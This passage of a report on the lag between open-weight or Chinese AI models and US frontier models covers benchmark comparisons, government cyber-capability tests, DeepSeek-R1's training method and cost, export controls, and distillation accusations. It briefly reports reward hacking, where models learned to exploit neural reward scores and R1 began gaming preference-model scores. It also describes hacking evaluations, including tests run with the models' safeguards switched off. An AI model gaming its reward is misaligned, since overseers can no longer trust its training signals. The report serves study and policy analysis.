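| Combined rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, all in science or mathematics, but its combined rating is 199 points lower, mainly because of the first three rows. Even in those rows, GPT-5.5's percentage scores suggest an advantage over DeepSeek smaller than 12 to 1. On the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times as high. Averaging over a whole test tends to shrink the ratio, because the test mixes easy tasks that both models solve with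 hard ones that neither can.

CAISI had found the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93.1% on the SMT mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

### The case against CAISI's figure

CAISI has a reason to prefer tests on which Chinese models do badly, because its duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Outsiders cannot check the PortBench result, because CAISI has not published the test.

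Two benchmarks also carry two-fifths of the weight in the combined rating, because CAISI weighted five fields equally and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only one benchmark each in abstract reasoning and hacking. CAISI estimated the hacking score statistically from a subset of the tasks. The lag would have been shorter with more weight on mathematics and science. DeepSeek's GPQA result shows that CAISI had set the model up correctly for answering questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model was working properly in long tasks with tools.

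A commenter on the 17-benchmark study also pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores differ from the official ones. CAISI gives Claude Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%, while the official figures are about 69% and 85%. CAISI attributes the difference to how it averages results. Its method lowered both American scores by about 6 points, so the averaging is probably not why DeepSeek scored 33 points below GPT-5.5.

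There are also good reasons to take CAISI's figure seriously. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it published findings that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. The 17-benchmark study, which has no connection with the US government, also found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests.

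Other measurements of V4 Pro give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker based on Artificial Analysis's main index, puts it level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lag of only 2.2 months. A lag of eight months is probably about right for unfamiliar puzzles and long practical tasks, but much too long for exam-style mathematics.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

The 17-benchmark study finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The online tracker shows nearly the opposite, with the lag peaking at 9.8 months in December 2024 and falling to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. That peak is the lag for DeepSeek-V3, which came out 25 days before R1, so a trend that starts in the winter of 2024–25 will rise or fall depending on which of the two models it starts from. V3's estimated lag also depends on the index used.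 The tracker matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, but on Epoch's index V3 was only about three and a half months behind.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed developer takes the lead with a new kind of model and open developers then catch up. The paper divides the period since 2022 into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and concludes that open models have caught up twice as fast in each new era as in the one before. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of "agentic" models, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

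The cycles also appear in Epoch's data, where the gap closed in mid-2024 and reopened with reasoning models. The apparent halving of the lag is less convincing, because it rests on three eras and depends on the starting model. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. That is faster than 8.5 months but not twice as fast. Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but this is also weak evidence of a trend because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. The record suggests that the lag has moved up and down within a range of months since 2024, but it is too short and noisy to show a steady direction.

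### The gap between China and the United States

A national comparison includes closed Chinese models and leaves out open American ones such as Llama and Ergo. Stanford HAI's AI Index compares the Arena scores of the top American and Chinese models. The American model led by 9.26% in January 2024, which means that users would have preferred it roughly two times in three. By February 2025 the lead was 1.70%. The 2026 edition reports that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model that month, and that the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. That is about 40 points, or 56% of votes.

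Epoch AI finds a larger and more persistent gap on the ECI. Every model to take first place since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The average is about twice Epoch's October 2025 estimate for open-weight models, partly because Llama models from Meta, an American company, kept the open-weight lag short in 2024. SPAR Research found that the measured gap between the two countries varies almost fivefold depending on the metric, so a claim that China has "caught up" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the metric.

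Even the longest of these national lags is close to one year, the low end of the one to three years that Leopold Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive, and the average is well under a year. But the American lead, though modest, never disappeared, and it has lasted much longer than any single company's.

### Hacking ability

General scores can be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. Cloutier and colleagues built a composite of coding, research and office tasks on which K3 may score above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

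The British and American governments tested the same model, Kimi K3, on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into a working attack, earning credit for every stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The American models reached the highest stage, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

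In a second test, the models tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public could not have got the same help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

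Yet a model can be this far behind in ability and only months behind in time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. It matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both of the joint tests, so it was probably no more than about eight months behind. The gap in ability was so wide because some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured had come only in April, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a later estimate, from October 2026, that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking ability.

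Developers' choices may make the hacking lag even harder to predict from general scores. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A model that is months behind can also still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. In tests that Epoch AI published in October 2026, another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

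## How did followers reproduce new methods within months?

The best-documented case of a follower catching up is DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and revealed very little about how it trained the model. DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, 130 days later and published its method. Comparing what the two companies wrote helps show which parts of a new method secrecy protected.

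### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1-preview, revealed the general method. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers, more productive. Two charts showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, rose steadily as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning and as the model spent longer on each question. The announcement included o1-preview's chains of thought for a few hard problems.

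OpenAI withheld almost everything else. The short training section of its *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report, lists only broad types of data, such as public web pages, paywalled archives and custom datasets. It does not give the model's size, the learning algorithm, the training questions or how OpenAI scored the answers. ChatGPT users saw a summary of each chain of thought instead of the original. OpenAI's stated reasons for this included "competitive advantage", user experience and a wish to monitor the model's reasoning.

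OpenAI had a sound competitive reason to hide o1's chains of thought, because a rival could have trained its own model to imitate them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) points out that a limited amount of such imitation is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner. But a rival could also use reinforcement learning to make a model develop its own chains of thought, and OpenAI had just announced that this worked.

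Even after the announcement, outsiders could still pursue the wrong methods. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), recalls that they had only "potentially misleading blog posts" to go on. One theory was that o1 relied on explicit search, in which a program explores many possible lines of reasoning and picks the best, but R1 did not use it.

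### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model that could only continue text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that it sends each token (a word or fragment of a word) through a few specialised parts of the model and leaves the rest idle. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which makes it much cheaper to train than a conventional model of the same size. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Epoch AI estimates the compute with a standard rule of thumb:

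operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, reinforcement learning, in detail. The team gave V3-Base tens of thousands of questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a program could check. A mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code had to pass a set of tests. The team left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. It also did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit errors in such a network's scoring.

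The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers to a question with one another. For each question the model writes a group of 16 answers. If r₁ to r₁₆ are their rewards, the "advantage" of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r₁₆) ÷ standard deviation of r₁ … r₁₆

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a larger effect. The algorithm also limits how far one update can change the model, and applies a small penalty if the model moves too far from an earlier copy of itself.

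If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason the base model matters so much. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts, and so learn nothing, about 85% of the time, whereas one that solves it 15% of the time fails all 16 only about 7% of the time.

The usual algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partial answer how good the finished one will be. This is especially difficult for reasoning models, which often change course partway through. GRPO replaces the second network with the group's average score, which saves memory and compute. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore made training easier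 and less computationally demanding, but R1 probably did not depend on it.

After 10,400 steps of this training, each with 32 questions, the model's accuracy on AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. The model had no worked examples to learn from during this stage, but its answers became much longer, and it started to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in its answers.

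R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese and wrote poorly on general subjects. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained it again in four stages:

1. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, used human annotators and V3 to make them more readable, and trained V3-Base to imitate them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
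3. It used the resulting model to generate solutions to many more problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other ordinary tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
4. It finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, it added scores from models trained to predict which answers people prefer. It stopped there because longer training on those scores taught the model to game them.

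*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives scores for each stage. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers therefore supplied nearly all of the mathematical ability, and the later stages mainly made the model pleasant to use. OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2% on AIME. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek quoted scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six.

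The main training runs were short. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about another 80. DeepSeek also had a version of R1 well before the release. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, mentions that the company had already used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. DeepSeek had published GRPO even before OpenAI announced o1, and it had spent much of 2024 developing V3's architecture. Epoch AI concluded that building a strong, cheap base model was most of the difficulty. The 130 days therefore measure how long a well-prepared follower needed to add one new method. A company without a model like V3 would have needed much longer.

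### What R1 cost

R1 became famous as a model that a Chinese start-up built for about $6 million while American companies were spending billions. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. The $6 million figure is accurate but covers only part of DeepSeek's spending. The table combines the costs DeepSeek published for V3 and R1.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
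| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying the chip time used in the official training run by an assumed rental price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, and it is not what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The last three rows add up to $294,000. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) gives about that sum as the cost of R1, but the article explains that it is in addition to the cost of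 V3.

Epoch AI found no evidence for some people's suspicion that DeepSeek had hidden the true cost of the training run. It thought the chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, since the chips had run at only about 23% of their theoretical speed.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to comparing the cost of one DeepSeek training run with other companies' entire budgets. He wrote that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions. He also cited a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of that number. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but his comparison of one training run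 with another is fair.

Prices are also a poor guide to cost. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, but Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

Comparing compute avoids some of these problems but requires guesswork about OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, most of them for V3's pretraining. Its estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, but Epoch calls that figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. DeepSeek may therefore have matched o1 with a tenth of the compute, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

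### How methods reach followers

DeepSeek drew much of what it needed from published research. V3 is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and GRPO modifies PPO, which OpenAI researchers published the same year. DeepSeek then spread the method further by publishing its own paper. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. DeepSeek denies that R1 was trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, and other groups' replication attempts suggest that the method works without them.

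Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that runners found the barrier easier to break once one of them had done it. A company that knows a method works can commit people and chips to it with much less risk. Several companies besides DeepSeek released reasoning models within months of o1, and Moonshot's Kimi 1.5 came out on the same day as R1. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If it is true, Anthropic had reproduced the method long before it released a product.

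The same thing had happened in biology. In late 2020, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins far better than earlier programs. A small academic team knew the outline of the design but not the detailed architecture or the training methods. Within seven months it had built RoseTTAFold, which came close, scoring about 80% on one measure of accuracy from the field's main competition, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, RoseTTAFold also used about half as much compute to train. The team published on the same day that DeepMind revealed its full method, so it can't have worked from DeepMind's paper. The 10-point gap is still substantial, and the missing details may explain much of it.

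People who change employers carry knowledge that companies never publish. Anthropic is the clearest example. Amodei writes that while at OpenAI, he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems with more training. They then built one of OpenAI's two closest rivals. Researchers have also moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral. However, no one seems to have measured how much such moves shorten a follower's lag. The largest companies can also usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

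Even a follower that learns no secrets gains from the falling cost of training. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, through many small improvements and a few large ones. He therefore argued that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve, not a breakthrough in the economics of AI. He estimated that by the start of 2025, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less to train than Sonnet had. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet and counted that as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. V3's $5.6 million would fit that trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million, which is consistent with the "few tens of millions" he gave as Sonnet's training cost. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate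 the expected saving.

This argument depends on Amodei's estimates of the trend and of V3's quality, and on a cost for Sonnet that he did not disclose exactly. But other evidence supports it. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks, a difference Epoch AI attributes to V3's better algorithms. Epoch AI also judged at the time that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency.

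### Whether R1 was an unusually easy case

Reasoning models may have been easier to copy than most advances. Amodei described early 2025 as a temporary "crossover point", when reinforcement learning on chains of thought was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Any company with a good base model could afford to join in, but he expected this to end quickly as the leaders increased their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also thought that DeepSeek had been lucky with its timing, and that American companies were clearly ahead again within two weeks.

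Amodei seems to have been right about why R1 was cheap but too confident about what would follow. In late 2026, Chinese companies' reasoning models were still only months behind. The gaps were widest in long practical tasks and hacking, for which a developer needs realistic practice environments as well as questions with known answers. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each attempt took too long to check, and R1 improved on V3 much less in software engineering than in mathematics.

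### Whether followers can overcome a tenfold gap in compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether greater efficiency could make up for a gap that large. A follower narrows the gap only through improvements that help it more than they help the leader, since a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

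Copying largely fails this test because the leaders also copy others. They read academic papers, hire from universities and smaller companies, and can examine open-weight models more closely than others can examine theirs. Amodei expected American companies to apply whatever was new in DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions of dollars.

Copying is also slow and expensive. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in that time. Followers also have to find out which details of the method matter. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to do so if they could copy the results.

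A follower with few chips might have better ideas because scarcity gives it a reason to take risks on methods that save compute, such as DeepSeek's GRPO and its memory-saving design for V3. A leader might avoid such risks because it would lose much more from a failed run. However, leaders can test more ideas and check whether they still work at large scale. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so they help the leaders most. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

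Epoch AI thinks training on a rival's outputs is the one method that clearly favours followers, but doubts that even this can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it admits that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning could change this.

This conclusion is compatible with lags of only a few months. Suppose that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year and that every developer spends four times as much each year. What each developer can achieve with its budget then grows 16-fold a year. A follower that always spends a tenth as much as the leader, and learns of improvements at the same time, will stay log 10 ÷ log 16 years, or about ten months, behind. If the spending gap widened to a hundredfold, the lag would double to about 20 months. The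 growth rates are only illustrative, but the ten-month result is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. The calculation suggests that the short lags of these years depended on rapid progress and on a compute gap that did not grow much.

Grok 4 performed worse than GPT-5 despite a much larger training run, so more compute does not guarantee a better model. But a company can correct poor use of its chips more easily than a shortage of them.

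### Chips and export controls

DeepSeek could reproduce o1 partly because it could still get suitable chips. In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, barring Nvidia's H100 but allowing the H800, which had slower connections between chips. The government banned the H800 in October 2023, so DeepSeek probably received most of its H800s before then. Amodei thought that DeepSeek's other reported chips included some of types still legal in January 2025 and some that were probably smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

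R1's success therefore does not show that the controls had failed. DeepSeek was using chips from before the ban, so the controls had not yet had their full effect, and a training run on 2,048 chips is small enough to be possible under fairly strict rules. Amodei argued that the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, which he thought the most advanced AI would require. He wrote that a country might hide $1 billion of chip purchases, but hardly $100 billion.

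The controls may also have unintentionally helped DeepSeek. Its engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow connections, and Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes companies to become more efficient. Amodei disagreed. He thought DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals and that its engineers were simply very good. If the report of 50,000 chips is accurate, he is probably right about 2024, but DeepSeek would then be weak evidence of how followers cope with a severe shortage.

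Amodei expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. By April 2026, Epoch AI found, the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. It guessed that the gap in total compute had hardly changed, and thought this was why Chinese models had not fallen far behind. It doubted that the gap would narrow in the next two or three years, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips while Chinese companies faced export controls and weaker domestic chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, had also suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Epoch AI was much less certain about the longer term, since Chinese companies might smuggle chips, rent them through foreign cloud services or eventually get enough from Chinese manufacturers.

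## How much of the catching up was done by distillation?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for instance, distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash series (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). But American companies and officials have accused most of the leading Chinese developers of distilling rivals' models without permission, on a very large scale. If distillation explains most of China's progress, Chinese companies have kept up largely because the leaders let outsiders use their models.

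### Two ways to copy a model

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described at Google in 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For a language model, training reduces the following quantity at each position in a text:

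loss = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) ÷ q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w, q(w) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

An outside developer usually can't do this, because companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal its full probabilities. The outsider can still collect text that the teacher has written and fine-tune the student on it. The loss for each token w that the teacher wrote is then simply

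loss = −log q(w)

*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this second form sequence-level distillation. Epoch AI considers this use of "distillation" incorrect, but most people now use the word for both forms.

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 70% to "big", 20% to "large" and 10% to "huge" as the next word, while the student assigns them 50%, 30% and 20%. The first loss is about 0.085, and the student learns from all three of the teacher's probabilities at once. A student trained only on text gets one sampled word, most often "big", for which its loss is 0.69. Averaged over many samples, the second loss is 0.887, which is the first loss plus 0.802, a constant that depends only on the teacher. Both methods therefore train the student towards the same target, but text conveys less information per token, so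 the student needs more tokens.

### The imitation models of 2023

Cheap imitation of ChatGPT began within months of its release. In March 2023, Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca. They made it by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison, the team preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

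Vicuna followed about two weeks later. University researchers spent around $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They had GPT-4 grade the answers and reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

In May a Google engineer's memo leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The engineer argued that outsiders working with LLaMA were quickly closing the gap with Google and OpenAI, and that neither company had anything that would stop them. One of the memo's charts used the grades GPT-4 had given Vicuna.

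Those grades turned out to be misleading. Later that month, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of different sizes on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the training had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but their answers were more often wrong.

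Adding more imitation data hardly helped, but starting from a larger base model did. The imitation models also improved on a narrow task if the team collected data for it. The study concluded that open developers should build stronger base models rather than imitate closed ones. The memo's prediction that followers would catch up was closer to the truth than this study might suggest, but the memo's main evidence in 2023 was weak.

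### What reasoning traces changed

Reasoning models gave student models better material to imitate, because a chain of thought includes the intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts that a finished answer mostly leaves out. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, but DeepSeek let anyone read R1's and released the model under a licence that allows distillation.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect itself. It used the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected while training R1, most of them worked solutions, to fine-tune small models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Epoch AI gives these results for the Qwen models:

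| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

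The largest student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME. The smallest lost most of R1's ability on AIME, and on GPQA's four-option science questions it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA scores fell much faster than MATH scores as the students got smaller, perhaps because GPQA requires more specialist knowledge and a small model can store less of it.

Epoch AI seems to be mistaken in saying that these students learned from R1's full probabilities. DeepSeek's paper and *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) both describe ordinary fine-tuning on text. A company without access to a teacher's weights could therefore have used the same method, provided it could obtain the chains of thought. The method has since improved. Yan and colleagues at Alibaba report that their 4-billion-parameter student beats several models of around 32 billion parameters.

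DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distilling R1 into it. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. For a small model, distillation took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning.

The students were already capable models, however. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb (6 × 32 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens), slightly more than DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3. Distillation gave the model R1's way of reasoning, but most of its knowledge came from Alibaba's pretraining. This fits the Berkeley study's conclusion that the base model matters most, and Toner's point that distillation lets a developer speed up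 or skip some stages of training but can't reproduce a whole model.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI and its partners suspected DeepSeek from the start. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for programmers, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In early 2026, OpenAI warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies, Computer Weekly reported. DeepSeek's denial concerns R1's reasoning examples, but the company has acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

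Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. The prompts concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

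The three companies issued no official response at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies*. Many people were unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The complaint about Anthropic's consistency is fair, but it isn't evidence about whether the three companies distilled Claude.

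In September, Anthropic published much larger figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table combines its two accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February account | Exchanges with Claude, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May to July 2026) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July 2026) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July 2026) |
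| Zhipu AI | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July 2026) |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April 2026) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |

Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude's chains of thought to help train three generations of Qwen models. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' work. If so, anyone who tested those models through the companies' own services could have been partly measuring Claude. Testers who ran the downloaded weights on their own chips, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, would have avoided this.

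The US government supported the general accusation. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described distillation as the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI, and dated the distillation campaigns to at least late 2024. They also thought the Chinese government had probably known about them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

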